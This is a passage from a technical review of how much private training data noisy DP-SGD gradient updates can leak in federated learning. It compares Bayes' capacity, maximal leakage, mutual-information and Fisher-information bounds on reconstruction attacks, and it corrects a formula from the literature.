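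The limit is exact for some goals. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for any prior that gives every secret some probability, the expected gain grows by a factor of exactly the capacity if a correct guess is rewarded in inverse proportion to the secret's prior probability. Under the prior (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the chance of naming the record grew by a factor of only 1.28. If a correct guess of A earns 0.5 and a correct guess of B or C earns 1, every guess is worth 0.25 before the update, and the best strategy afterwards is worth 0.44, or 1.76 times as much.

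Alvim and colleagues also describe a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it. If one person in 125 has cancer, "no cancer" remains the best guess even after a positive result, so the test does not help someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. The test's capacity is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83. For someone who values a correct guess of "cancer" 124 times as much as a correct guess of "no cancer", the test multiplies the expected value of their guess by the full 1.83. An attacker who only wants to be right may gain much less than the capacity allows, and *Bayes Security* (2020) notes that the gap depends on how far the real prior is from uniform.

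The theorem fails when gains can be negative. Suppose the attacker scores 1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and may decline to answer. With three equally likely records, the attacker does best before the update by declining, which scores 0. After a low reading, guessing A has an expected score of about 0.3, so the expected gain rises from zero to a positive number, and the ratio of the two is infinite.

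The theorem also assumes that the attacker maximises the ordinary average of the gains. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) considers attackers who average differently. For an attacker who averages the square roots of the gains and then squares the result, the limit is the square of the capacity, or 3.1 in the three-record example.

### Maximal leakage

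An attacker may want something related to the record rather than the record itself, such as the home address of the person in a photograph. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) model an attacker who wants to guess a quantity U that depends on the secret, possibly with some randomness. The observation carries information about U only through the secret, and the system's designer does not know U. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation can multiply the chance of guessing U correctly, over every possible choice of U.

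There are infinitely many choices of U, but the answer is just the logarithm of the Bayes' capacity, calculated over the secrets with non-zero prior probability. By the argument with m(y), no U can exceed it. To find a U that attains it, Issa and colleagues split the more likely secrets into pieces, each as probable as the least likely secret. For example, under the prior (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), record A might be a photograph that fits two people equally well. An attacker who wants to name the person then has four equally likely answers: two for A, one for B and one for C. The update raises the chance of success from 25% to 44%, again a factor of 1.76. The calculation is the same as with the inverse gains, but this attacker only wants to guess correctly.

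The limit also holds under several changes to the attack. Issa and colleagues prove that it stays the same if the attacker chooses what to guess only after seeing the update, makes several guesses, or accepts an answer within a set distance of the truth. The attacker's success before seeing the update must be measured with the same number of guesses and the same tolerance. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022) consider an attacker who assigns a probability to each possible answer and earns a reward that depends on the probability given to the true one. Maximal leakage is still an upper limit for every non-negative reward rule.

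Bayes' capacity also limits what an update reveals about people whose records are not in the batch. Alvim and colleagues prove that a channel's capacity limits what it reveals about any secret correlated with its input, whatever correlations the attacker knows. If a client trains on one man's genome, the capacity limits the factor by which the update improves guesses about his brother's. Swanberg and colleagues' bound for several targets requires independent records, so it does not cover relatives.

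All these factors are averages over the possible observations, and a single observation can reveal far more. For example, suppose a mechanism with 1,000 possible secrets publishes the secret one time in a million and otherwise publishes nothing. Its capacity is about 1.001, although each failure exposes the secret completely. Issa and colleagues accept this because they assume that designers tolerate catastrophic failures if they are rare enough. A data holder who doesn't can use pointwise maximal leakage, a variant that Kurri and colleagues discuss, which measures the leakage from one particular observation.

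### Basic properties

If the update reveals nothing, every row of the channel is the same. The column maxima are then the entries of a single row, which sum to 1, so the capacity is 1. If the update reveals everything about N possible secrets, the capacity is N, because each secret has its own observation and the channel is the identity matrix. A channel's capacity is at most its number of secrets or its number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. Adding candidate secrets can raise the capacity but never lower it.

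Processing the update after its release cannot raise the capacity. Let R(y, z) be the probability that the processing turns y into z. The largest entry in column z of the combined channel is at most Σ_y m(y)R(y, z). For each y, the probabilities R(y, z) sum to 1 over z, so summing these bounds over z gives Σ_y m(y), the original capacity. Compressing the noisy gradient, dividing it by L or passing it to an optimiser therefore doesn't help the attacker. Processing can also leave the capacity unchanged. Rounding the released number to low, middle or high does so in the three-record example, because with equally likely records the best guess depends only on which of the three ranges the number falls in.

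Issa and colleagues show that if an attacker sees several updates that depend on the same secret and have independent noise, the combined capacity is at most the product of the separate capacities. In training, each gradient also depends on earlier noisy updates, because they changed the parameters. Issa and colleagues' conditional version of maximal leakage accounts for this by taking the worst case over what the attacker has already seen. The product bound can quickly become uninformative. For two updates in the three-record example, it is 3.1, which is above the maximum possible capacity of 3 for three secrets.

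### Why the gradient computation drops out

Calculating the capacity of a real DP-SGD step directly would require the clipped gradient of every possible batch. Biswas and colleagues avoid this with a lemma. Call the deterministic part of the step G and the noise-adding part D. The row of the combined channel for a given batch is then a copy of D's row for that batch's gradient. If two batches have the same gradient, the row appears twice. Repeating rows or changing their order has no effect on the largest entry in any column. As long as every row of D appears at least once,

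Bayes' capacity of G followed by D = Bayes' capacity of D.

A data holder can therefore work with only the noise and the set of possible clipped gradients, ignoring the network, the loss function and the data. Because real gradients are continuous, the sum of column maxima becomes an integral over y of the largest density that any gradient gives to y. Biswas and colleagues evaluate this integral for Gaussian noise and for von Mises–Fisher noise, which perturbs only a gradient's direction.

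Clipping is part of G, but it keeps D's maximal leakage finite by bounding the gradients D can receive. Issa and colleagues show that adding noise to a number that could take any real value gives infinite maximal leakage. For every possible released value, some secret would put the peak of the noise exactly there, so the integral adds up the same peak height along the whole number line.

The lemma requires every gradient that D accepts to come from some batch, though different batches may share a gradient. Biswas and colleagues state this condition in their 2025 version of the result. Suppose record B does not exist, so the gradient is always −1 or 1. The column maxima are then 0.69, 0.24 and 0.69, and the capacity is 1.62. If D also accepts a gradient of 0, its capacity is 1.76. Rows for gradients that no batch produces can raise a column's maximum but never lower it, so the capacity of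 D alone is an upper bound when the condition fails.

When the secret is a single record, the gradient can't reach every vector within the clipping limit in a network like the one Biswas and colleagues use in their experiments. The first layer has 256 inputs and 50 neurons, so its gradient has 12,800 entries. Each entry is one of 256 pixel values multiplied by one of 50 numbers, so 306 numbers determine the whole gradient. Most vectors of 12,800 entries are therefore not the gradient of any image. Averages over a large batch are less restricted, but Biswas and colleagues don't show that they reach every vector within the limit.

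The attacker's candidate list can give a tighter limit. An attacker choosing among 1,000 candidates faces a channel with at most 1,000 distinct rows, so that channel's capacity is at most 1,000, however large the capacity of D is. A data holder can use the smaller of the two limits.

### From a factor to a chance of success

The theorem limits an attacker's final chance of identifying the secret to b times the capacity. This sets no limit if the capacity is 1/b or more, but if b is as small as the 10⁻³⁸⁴ in the earlier batch example, even an enormous capacity may be harmless.

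The factor alone is not enough to distinguish harmless cases from serious ones. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, a system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals the password of one user chosen at random. For an attacker who wants the whole list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an attacker who needs only any one user's password, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰.

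The difference between the final and the prior chance separates these two cases. Finding the largest difference over all priors is hard, however. Alvim and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given channel can raise the chance of an exact guess by at least a given amount. Issa and colleagues provide a simple substitute. Since the prior chance is at least the final chance divided by the capacity, the rise is at most

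1 − 1/capacity.

For the three-record channel, the limit is 43 percentage points, but the actual rise with equally likely records is 26. The limit can be calculated without a prior, but it is not very informative when the capacity is large. At a capacity of 100, it allows a rise of 99 points.

### Ranking mechanisms by capacity

Biswas and colleagues call one way of adding noise safer than another if its Bayes' capacity is lower. This ranking is correct for an attacker who gets one guess at the exact batch when all batches are equally likely, because the capacity is the factor by which seeing the noisy gradient multiplies that attacker's chance of being right. But the comparison must use the capacities of the full channels, from batch to noisy gradient. If no batch can produce some gradients, the capacities of the noise steps alone are only upper bounds, and the method with the smaller bound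 may still leak more.

The ranking can be wrong for an attacker with a different goal, even when both capacities are exact. For example, two mechanisms could release information about a 256-pixel image in which each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The first tosses a coin and releases either the image or its negative (adapted from an example that Issa and colleagues discuss). The second releases half of the pixels exactly and hides the rest.

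| Mechanism | Bayes' capacity | Chance of naming the exact image | Lowest mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image or its negative | 2²⁵⁵ | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Half of the pixels | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 0.125 |

The first mechanism has a much higher capacity than the second, and it lets an attacker identify the exact image half the time. But each pixel is still equally likely to be black or white, so an attacker who wants a low mean squared error can do no better than guessing a plain grey image. The second mechanism lets an attacker halve that error, despite its lower capacity.

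Biswas and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a lower capacity need not mean less leakage as measured by mean squared error, although the two measures agreed in their experiments. They also wrote in that paper that a low capacity makes attacks less successful under any measure of similarity. This is true only as an upper limit on an attack's success, and for squared error the limit can be weak. Suppose we apply the theorem with gain defined as 1 minus the mean squared error. For the black-and-white image, the grey guess already has a gain of 0.75, and a perfect reconstruction has a gain of 1, which is only 1.33 times as much. The theorem therefore does not rule out perfect reconstruction when the capacity is above 1.33.

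In 2025, Biswas and colleagues conceded that, in general, one mechanism may protect better than another against one attack and worse against a different attack. A ranking that holds for every attack requires a stronger relation called refinement. Alvim and colleagues describe a theorem that one mechanism never leaks more than another, for any prior and gain function, exactly when it is equivalent to the other followed by further processing. Gaussian mechanisms that differ only in noise level meet this condition, because adding more Gaussian noise to the output of the less noisy one produces the noisier one. Raising σ with everything else fixed therefore never worsens privacy against any of these attacks. Biswas and colleagues note that refinement is usually too strong a requirement for comparing mechanisms in practice. When it fails, they recommend choosing a leakage measure that matches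 the attack the data holder wants to prevent.

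## How much Gaussian noise on a gradient can leak

The Bayes' capacity of a DP-SGD step depends only on the noise and the set of clipped gradients the client might add it to, not on how the gradients are computed. For Gaussian noise, the capacity has an exact formula. It grows very quickly with the number of parameters, whereas the bounds derived from differential privacy do not depend on this number.

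### From a sum to an integral

Write f(y | x) for the density that a noise-free gradient x gives to a released value y. The continuous form of the capacity is then

Bayes' capacity = ∫ max_x f(y | x) dy.

With one parameter, each possible gradient has a bell curve centered on it, and the capacity is the area under the upper outline of all the curves together. A single possible gradient gives an area of 1, and N gradients that are very far apart give an area close to N, because their curves hardly overlap.

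Biswas and colleagues introduced this integral in 2024 as the continuous version of Bayes' capacity. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa had already written the maximal leakage of continuous variables as the logarithm of the same integral in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019).

For records A, B and C, whose clipped gradients are −1, 0 and 1, the area at σ = 1 is 1.77. This matches the value from the table of low, middle and high readings, apart from rounding. If the gradient could be any number from −1 to 1, the area would rise only to 1.80, because the extra curves lie between the existing ones and add little to the outline.

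### The formula for a clipped gradient

Suppose the noise-free gradient can be any vector of length at most r, and the noise has standard deviation s in each coordinate. Measuring every length in units of s does not change what the attacker can learn, so the capacity depends only on p and the ratio ρ = r/s.

The integral splits into two parts.

1. If y lies inside the ball, y is itself a possible gradient, so the largest density at y is the peak of the noise distribution. This part of the integral is the ball's volume multiplied by the height of the peak.
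2. If y lies outside, the most likely gradient is the nearest point on the ball's surface. The largest density is then the density of noise whose length is the distance from y to the surface.

With one parameter, the ball is the interval from −r to r. Its length is 2r and the peak height is 1/(s√(2π)), so the inside contributes 0.798ρ. Outside the interval are the two halves of a bell curve, moved apart but unchanged in shape, so together they contribute 1. The capacity is therefore 1 + 0.798ρ.

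For p parameters, write t for the distance from the surface, in units of s. The capacity is

ρ^p / (2^(p/2) Γ(p/2 + 1)) + [2 / (2^(p/2) Γ(p/2))] ∫₀^∞ (t + ρ)^(p−1) e^(−t²/2) dt,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The factor (t + ρ)^(p−1) appears because a shell further from the centre has a larger surface. For two and three parameters, the formula gives

p = 2: 1 + 1.253ρ + 0.5ρ²

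p = 3: 1 + 1.596ρ + ρ² + 0.266ρ³.

At ρ = 1 these are 2.75 and 3.86.

### An error in the published formula

Biswas and colleagues derive the same result for c = 1, but the theorem they print in both 2024 and 2025 has an extra factor of 2 in the part from outside the ball. The error is clear at radius 0, where there is only one possible gradient. The update then reveals nothing, so the capacity must be 1, but the printed formula gives 2.

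The proof is correct, but the theorem omits a factor of one half that appears in the proof's last displayed line, where it cancels the 2 in the formula for the surface area of a sphere. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2023) derive the same integral in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage*, but use it to bound how much worse a model performs on new data than on its training data. Their version has no extra 2 and gives 1 at radius 0.

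The error matters most in small examples. With three parameters and ρ = 1, the printed formula gives 7.46 instead of 3.86. In a large model, the error roughly doubles the capacity, but this adds only about 0.69 to its natural logarithm, which is negligible next to the values below.

### Growth with the number of parameters

With thousands of parameters, the integral is easier to work with when rewritten as an average over pure noise. *Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity* (Mourtada, 2023) uses this form.

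Let X be a noise vector measured in units of s, so each coordinate has standard deviation 1, and let θ be a possible gradient in the same units. The released value X is exp(θ·X − ‖θ‖²/2) times as likely if the gradient was θ as if it was zero. The capacity is the average, over draws of X, of the largest such ratio over all possible gradients. When the possible gradients fill a ball of radius ρ around zero and X is at least ρ long, the ratio is largest for the θ of length ρ that points in the same direction as X, where it equals exp(ρ‖X‖ − ρ²/2).

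In high dimensions, the length of X barely varies. It is approximately normal with mean √p and variance 1/2. Averaging exp(ρ‖X‖) therefore gives about exp(ρ√p + ρ²/4), and

log capacity ≈ ρ√p − ρ²/4

when ρ is well below √p. With the 13,700 parameters of Biswas and colleagues' network and ρ = 1, this comes to 116.8 nats. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits, so this is about 168 bits. The corresponding capacity is about 5 × 10⁵⁰.

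| Parameters p | Bayes' capacity at ρ = 1 | Log capacity (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 3.86 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 17,000 | 9.7 |
| 13,700 | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 116.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁴³⁴ | 999.7 |

Testing for one known record involves a single direction, but the capacity accounts for every possible gradient at once. Whichever way the noise vector points, some possible gradient points the same way. The noise vector gets longer as the number of parameters grows, so it can resemble a gradient more strongly. An attacker can gain a factor as large as 5 × 10⁵⁰ only by starting with at least that many candidates, and whether a factor that large is informative for a realistic attacker is a separate question.

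If the clipping norm, step size and noise stay fixed, the bound in Issa, Esposito and Gastpar's paper grows with the number of dimensions, as the table shows. They write that it goes to 0, which is wrong under those conditions. Mourtada proves that the log capacity approaches a constant if the ball's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√p. To keep the log capacity fixed as a model grew, a data holder would therefore have to raise σ in proportion to √p. Holding it to 1 nat for the network with 13,700 parameters would take a σ of about 117, almost a hundred times the 1.23 in Biswas and colleagues' experiment.

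The formula also shows that when ρ is well below √p, halving the noise σ roughly doubles the log capacity, which means squaring the capacity. When the noise is extremely small, the part from inside the ball dominates, and each further halving of σ multiplies the capacity by about 2^p.

### Batch size

The right value of ρ depends on how many records the attacker doesn't know. For an informed attacker, who knows all but one, ρ = 1/σ. If k records are unknown, the sum of their clipped gradients can have a norm as large as kc, so ρ = k/σ. If the whole batch is unknown, ρ = L/σ.

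With σ = 1.23, L = 128 and p = 13,700, one unknown record gives ρ = 0.81 and a log capacity of 95 nats. An entirely unknown batch gives ρ = 104 and about 9,860 nats. The batch figure comes from the full integral because ρ is too close to √p = 117 for the simple approximation, which would give 9,470. The batch figure is less than 128 times 95 because each additional unknown record adds less than the one before, falling from 95 nats for the first to about 62 for the last.

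Biswas and colleagues define the secret as the whole batch, but their formula does not include L. In their algorithm, the client averages the clipped gradients and adds noise with standard deviation σ/L (for c = 1), but the formula uses σ. If the gradient is clipped as a single vector and the extra 2 is removed, the formula gives the right capacity for one unknown record. For the whole batch in this example, it gives a log capacity about a hundred times too small.

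### Data compression and the shape of the gradient set

The capacity integral has long been used in data compression. Suppose someone must choose a code for the released gradient y before seeing it and without knowing the noise-free gradient. A code based on a probability density q uses about −log q(y) nats to describe y, so more likely values get shorter descriptions. The code's regret is how many more nats it uses than the best code for a single noise-free gradient, where that gradient is chosen after seeing y.

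Yuri Shtarkov showed in 1987 that the smallest worst-case regret is the logarithm of ∫ max_x f(y | x) dy. The regret of a density q at y is the logarithm of the ratio max_x f(y | x) / q(y). If q is proportional to the upper outline, max_x f(y | x), this ratio equals the integral at every y. Any other density is lower than this one somewhere, since both have a total area of 1, and its regret there is larger. A log capacity of 168 bits therefore means that the best code chosen without knowing the gradient uses at most 168 bits more than one chosen knowing it.

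Mourtada studies how this regret depends on the shape of the set of possible gradients, and the results apply directly to Bayes' capacity. Let A be that set, measured in units of s. If A is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the capacity is the sum of its intrinsic volumes after dividing all lengths by √(2π). Intrinsic volumes measure a shape's size in each number of dimensions. In three dimensions they are 1, a multiple of the average width, half the surface area, and the ordinary volume. For a ball of radius ρ, the rescaled intrinsic volumes are the four terms 1, 1.596ρ, ρ² and 0.266ρ³.

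Real gradients rarely fill a ball, and for other shapes the most useful quantity is the Gaussian width,

w(A) = the average over noise X of max_θ θ·X,

where θ ranges over A. It measures how closely a possible gradient can line up with random noise. Mourtada shows that the log capacity is at most w(A) for any set, convex or not. The limit is very tight for the full ball at ρ = 1 and p = 13,700, where the width is 117.0 and the log capacity is 116.8.

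The width can be far smaller for gradients that a network can produce. For one unknown record in Biswas and colleagues' network, which has no biases, the first-layer gradient is a 256 × 50 table formed by multiplying 256 pixel values by 50 other numbers. This table has rank one, so it can line up with noise much less closely than an arbitrary table can. The best alignment between a random m × n table and a rank-one table of length 1 averages at most √m + √n. This bound is 23.1 for the first layer, compared with a width of about 113 if every entry could vary freely.

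The other two layers have 50 × 15 and 15 × 10 weights, and their gradients also have rank one. When the whole gradient is clipped to length c, the width of the full set is less than 27 at ρ = 1. This lowers the limit on the log capacity from 117 nats to 27, and the limit on the capacity from 5 × 10⁵⁰ to less than 10¹². The calculation uses only the network's layout and needs no assumption about which images are plausible.

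The same argument applies to a batch, because the possible sums of L clipped gradients form a set whose width is at most L times the width for one record. For L = 128 and σ = 1.23, the log capacity is therefore below 2,800 nats, compared with 9,860 for the full ball.

The attacker's prior knowledge can further shrink the set of possible gradients. If these gradients fall into N groups, the log capacity is at most log N plus the largest log capacity of any one group. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate photographs, but each might have been cropped or brightened slightly, which moves its gradient by at most 0.05 noise standard deviations. The choice among photographs contributes log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The versions of each photograph form a group that fits in a ball with ρ = 0.05 and contributes at most 5.9 nats. The total is therefore at most 12.8 nats, even if the small changes can point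 in any of the 13,700 directions.

Mourtada proves that this way of splitting a set is nearly the best possible. For a radius r, the set's covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius r needed to cover it. For every r, the log capacity is at most the logarithm of the covering number plus the largest Gaussian width of any part of the set that fits in one such ball. At the r that makes this sum smallest, the log capacity is also at least 1/600 of the sum. The covering number and the width are therefore the features of the set that matter, but only the upper limit is precise enough for a data holder to use.

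The capacity can be small even when the width is large. If there are only two possible gradients, the width grows in proportion to the distance between them, but the capacity never exceeds 2.

### Clipping by layer or by coordinate

Biswas and colleagues also consider networks with R layers, where each layer's gradient is clipped separately to length 1, and use a ball of radius R. By Pythagoras, the combined gradient has length at most √R, so their upper bound is valid but loose. There is also an exact answer, because the set of possible gradients is a product of balls, and Mourtada shows that the log capacity of a product is the sum of the log capacities of its parts.

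For the network with layers of 12,800, 750 and 150 parameters and σ = 1, the three methods give these values for one unknown record:

| Set of possible gradients | Log capacity (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ball of radius 3 | 349 |
| Ball of radius √3 | 202 |
| Three separate balls of radius 1 | 152 |

Even the exact value is higher than the 117 nats for a gradient clipped as a whole, because clipping each layer separately to the same norm allows a longer combined gradient.

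Issa, Esposito and Gastpar consider other ways of clipping. If the client clips each coordinate to between −c and c and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1, each coordinate is a one-parameter problem, so the capacity for p parameters is 1.80^p. For 13,700 parameters, the log capacity is about 8,040 nats. If the client instead limits the sum of the coordinates' absolute values to c, the Gaussian width is at most √(2 log 2p), which is 4.5 here. With Laplace noise of the same standard deviation, the log capacity is at most 1.41 nats for any number of parameters.

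These differences mostly reflect how much of the gradient remains after clipping. Under the coordinate limit, a gradient can be as long as 117c. Under the limit on the sum, a gradient whose 13,700 coordinates are all equally large shrinks to a length of c/117. The very low capacity then comes with a very weak training signal, and we can't tell from the capacities alone which method gives a more accurate model for the same leakage.

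The choice of c can have a similar effect when the client clips the whole gradient. If no record's gradient is longer than c/2, the client adds noise suited to gradients at least twice as long as the real ones. The possible gradients for one unknown record then fit in a ball with ρ = 1/(2σ), and the limit on the log capacity at σ = 1 falls from 117 nats to 58. Lowering c to match the gradients would remove this extra protection, even with σ unchanged.

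### Noise that changes only the direction

Von Mises–Fisher (VMF) noise gives a useful comparison because its capacity is simpler to derive. The client averages the clipped gradients, scales the average to length 1, and releases a random unit vector near it. If the scaled average is x, the density of releasing y is

f(y | x) = e^(κ x·y) / C,

where C makes the total probability 1. The concentration κ controls how closely y follows x, and κ = 0 makes every direction equally likely.

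Every unit vector y is itself a possible scaled average in this calculation, so the largest density at y always occurs at x = y and equals e^κ/C. This is the same height everywhere, and the integral is just that height times the surface area of the sphere:

Bayes' capacity = 2e^κ κ^(p/2−1) / (2^(p/2) Γ(p/2) I(κ)),

where I is the modified Bessel function of the first kind of order p/2 − 1, a standard function that comes from C. This agrees with Biswas and colleagues' formula, and here the 2 belongs. As κ approaches 0 the capacity approaches 1, as it should for noise that hides the direction completely. With three parameters, the formula reduces to 2κ/(1 − e^(−2κ)), or 2.31 at κ = 1.

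For a large model, it helps to divide the peak height by the average height over the sphere. The average of e^(κ x·y) over all directions y is about e^(κ²/(2p)) when κ is much smaller than p, so

log capacity ≈ κ − κ²/(2p).

At κ = 500 and p = 13,700, the log capacity is 500 − 9.1, or about 491 nats. It never exceeds κ, however many parameters the model has. But a fixed κ disturbs the direction more in a larger model, so dimension still affects VMF noise. With these values of κ and p, the released vector is typically about 88 degrees from the true direction.

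At ρ = 4.27, Gaussian noise turns a full-length gradient by about the same angle as VMF noise does, and its log capacity is 495 nats. By this measure, the two kinds of noise therefore leak almost equally when they change the gradient's direction equally. The Gaussian release also carries some information about the gradient's length, which the VMF release discards.

Including the batch size L raises the Gaussian capacity but leaves the VMF capacity unchanged. The client scales the average gradient to length 1 before adding VMF noise, so L drops out and the 491 nats apply to the whole batch. If an attacker knows all the records but one, 491 nats is only an upper limit on the leakage about the remaining record, because changing one record usually cannot turn the average in every direction. With Gaussian noise, ρ must be L/σ to cover the whole batch. Biswas and colleagues print the Gaussian formula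 without L, so setting it beside their VMF formula compares the leakage of a single record with that of a whole batch.

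## The case for bounds from mutual information and estimation error

Bayes' capacity limits how much an update can improve an attacker's expected score, but for squared error on images that limit is often too weak to be useful. Several researchers instead derive a lower bound on the attacker's average error after the update, given what the data distribution already reveals about the record. This bound depends on how much information the update carries and how uncertain the record was beforehand.

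### Mutual information and Fano's inequality

The entropy of a secret X is H(X) = −Σ π(x) log π(x). It is zero if the attacker already knows the secret, and log M if M possibilities are equally likely. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains after the attacker sees an observation Y. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

In the example with records A, B and C, the entropy falls from 1.10 nats to 0.89, so the mutual information is 0.21 nats. Mutual information never exceeds maximal leakage, which is 0.57 nats for the same channel.

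Fano's inequality turns the remaining entropy into a minimum chance of error. Suppose an attacker guesses wrongly with probability e. Someone who knows the guess needs at most two more facts to identify the record: whether the guess was right, and if not, which of the other M − 1 candidates is correct. The remaining entropy therefore satisfies

H(X|Y) ≤ −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e) + e log(M − 1).

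With three records and 0.89 nats of uncertainty remaining, the attacker's error probability e must be at least 0.35. The attacker is therefore right at most 65% of the time. The best attack succeeds 59% of the time.

In *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022) apply this inequality to an informed attacker who must guess one unknown field of a record. They solve it numerically for the smallest possible e. To limit the mutual information, they use differential privacy to bound the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. For any fixed distribution Q, the mutual information is at most the average KL divergence from Q to the update's distribution under each candidate.

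For one DP-SGD step, Bourne and Allison take Q to be the noise alone. A clipped gradient shifts the noise by at most 1/σ standard deviations, so

I(X; Y) ≤ 1/(2σ²) nats.

Guo and colleagues compare the candidates with one another. Two clipped gradients can be 2c apart, so their limit is 2/σ², four times as large.

At σ = 1 the smaller limit on mutual information is half a nat. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, Fano's inequality then allows a success rate of 13%, whereas the trade-off curve allows 1.8%. The limit on mutual information is nearly tight, since the update carries 0.498 nats if the candidates' gradients are all perpendicular, yet the best attack in that case succeeds only 1.7% of the time. Fano's inequality allows more because it uses only the mutual information, so it must also cover a release that carries half a nat by giving the right record 13% of the time and a random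 wrong one otherwise.

This also explains why the method did best in experiments where the release was either the true value or a uniformly random one. Guo and colleagues found that the limit exactly matched the best attack in those experiments. They also generalise the inequality to Rényi versions of mutual information, which can give tighter limits. At order infinity, the Rényi version they use equals the logarithm of the factor by which the update multiplies the chance of an exact guess. When the candidates are equally likely, that factor is the Bayes' capacity.

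### More candidates, more room for leakage

With M equally likely values, Fano's inequality implies that the success rate is at most (I + log 2)/log M, where I is the mutual information. The amount of information an update can safely carry therefore grows with log M. Guo and colleagues conclude that ε should also grow with log M, where ε is their limit on the KL divergence, not the ε of an (ε, δ) pair.

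Their bound allows an attacker to identify, with certainty, a secret with 10¹⁰ possible values at ε ≈ 23, although they suggest that this ε gives meaningful protection. Identifying the secret takes log 10¹⁰, or 23 nats, of information, and the bound allows that much to leak. Halving ε to 11.5 limits the success rate to 53%.

Two of their experiments show what the method can guarantee at more useful settings. One used a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from patients' attributes. The attacker knew everything about a patient except which of three variants of a gene they carried. Always guessing the most common variant is right 36.7% of the time. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the model's parameters, the bound limited the attacker's accuracy to about 43%, even though ε was about 2 and the noise made the model's predictions only moderately worse.

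In the other experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on one sentence ending in a secret token, chosen at random from 50,256. At ε = 6, the bound limited an attacker's chance of guessing the token to about 50%. Attacks that compared each token's likelihood before and after fine-tuning did considerably worse. Guo and colleagues suspect that their general limit on mutual information caused much of the gap.

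Fano's inequality applies only to exact guesses. Guo and colleagues suggest grouping values such as ages into ranges, but this is less natural for images, where the size of the error matters.

### Fisher information and unbiased attackers

Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of an update changes when the record changes slightly. Suppose an informed attacker knows the rest of the batch, and let J contain the derivative of the target's clipped gradient with respect to each of the record's d entries. For one DP-SGD step, the Fisher information matrix is

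F = JᵀJ / (σc)².

An attack is unbiased if, for every possible record, its reconstructions average to that record over many draws of the noise. The Cramér–Rao bound implies that an unbiased attack has a mean squared error of at least d/tr(F), where tr(F) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix F.

In the three-pixel example, with c = σ = 1, suppose the attacker knows that sᵢ is −0.4. The weight gradient is −0.4 times the image, so each pixel contributes 0.16 to the trace, and the lower bound on the error is 1/0.16 = 6.25. Dividing the noisy gradient by −0.4 achieves this error. But pixels lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who ignores the update and guesses mid-grey has an error of at most 0.25. The bound doesn't apply to mid-grey because it is a biased guess.

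Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten proposed Fisher information as a measure of leakage from machine-learning models in 2021. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, extended it to DP-SGD and used it to bound reconstruction error. They also derived a bound from Rényi differential privacy of order 2. For an unbiased attack on a number with a range of width w, the mean squared error is at least

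w² / (4(e^ε − 1)).

An unbiased estimate of an age between 0 and 100 is typically wrong by about 20 years when ε = 2. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives 154 years, although an attacker who always answers 50 is never wrong by more than 50 years.

The same problem affects their experiment on images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. They trained a classifier with 99.95% accuracy and found that the Fisher bound exceeded 1 for every training image. They call an error of 1 the threshold for perfect privacy, since any guess with pixels between 0 and 1 has an error of at most 1. By that standard, all the images were safe. Bourne and Allison object that guessing mid-grey for every pixel already gives an error far below this threshold. Guessing the average digit gives an even lower error, about 0.07 across the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. A reconstruction can therefore be much better than any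 blind guess even when the Fisher bound is above 1.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks use prior knowledge, such as the smoothness of images, and are probably biased. They suggest that this bias explains why some reconstructions in a test with almost no noise had a lower error than the bound allowed.

The general formulas cover biased attackers, but only if we know how much the attacker's average guess changes when the record changes. A constant guess doesn't change at all, so the bound reduces to the squared distance between the guess and the record.

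The van Trees inequality also covers every attacker, by adding information from the prior. If each pixel in the example followed a normal distribution with variance 1/12, the prior would contribute 12 to the Fisher information and the update 0.16. The error would be at least 1/12.16 = 0.082, compared with 0.083 before the update. This answer is sensible, but the method requires a smooth prior density, which images don't have. Bourne and Allison report that Maeng and colleagues (2023) created one by adding noise to the images, and that the resulting estimate failed against Maeng and colleagues' own attack when this noise was small.

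Fisher information is still useful for comparing records. In the test with almost no noise, an attack best reconstructed the images with the lowest bounds. Among small colour photographs, the most exposed were hard even for people to classify, while the least exposed were typical examples of their class. The scores depend on the training data, so Guo and colleagues advise keeping them secret. They also take a lot of computation, because J is a second derivative of the loss.

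### A channel model for federated learning

Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, use mutual information to bound squared error for any attacker, biased or not. For data D with d continuous entries and a released update W, they prove that

mean squared error ≥ e^(2h(D)/d) / (2πe) · e^(−2I(D; W)/d).

Here h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. The first factor measures how spread out the data are, and the second determines how quickly leaked information can reduce the error.

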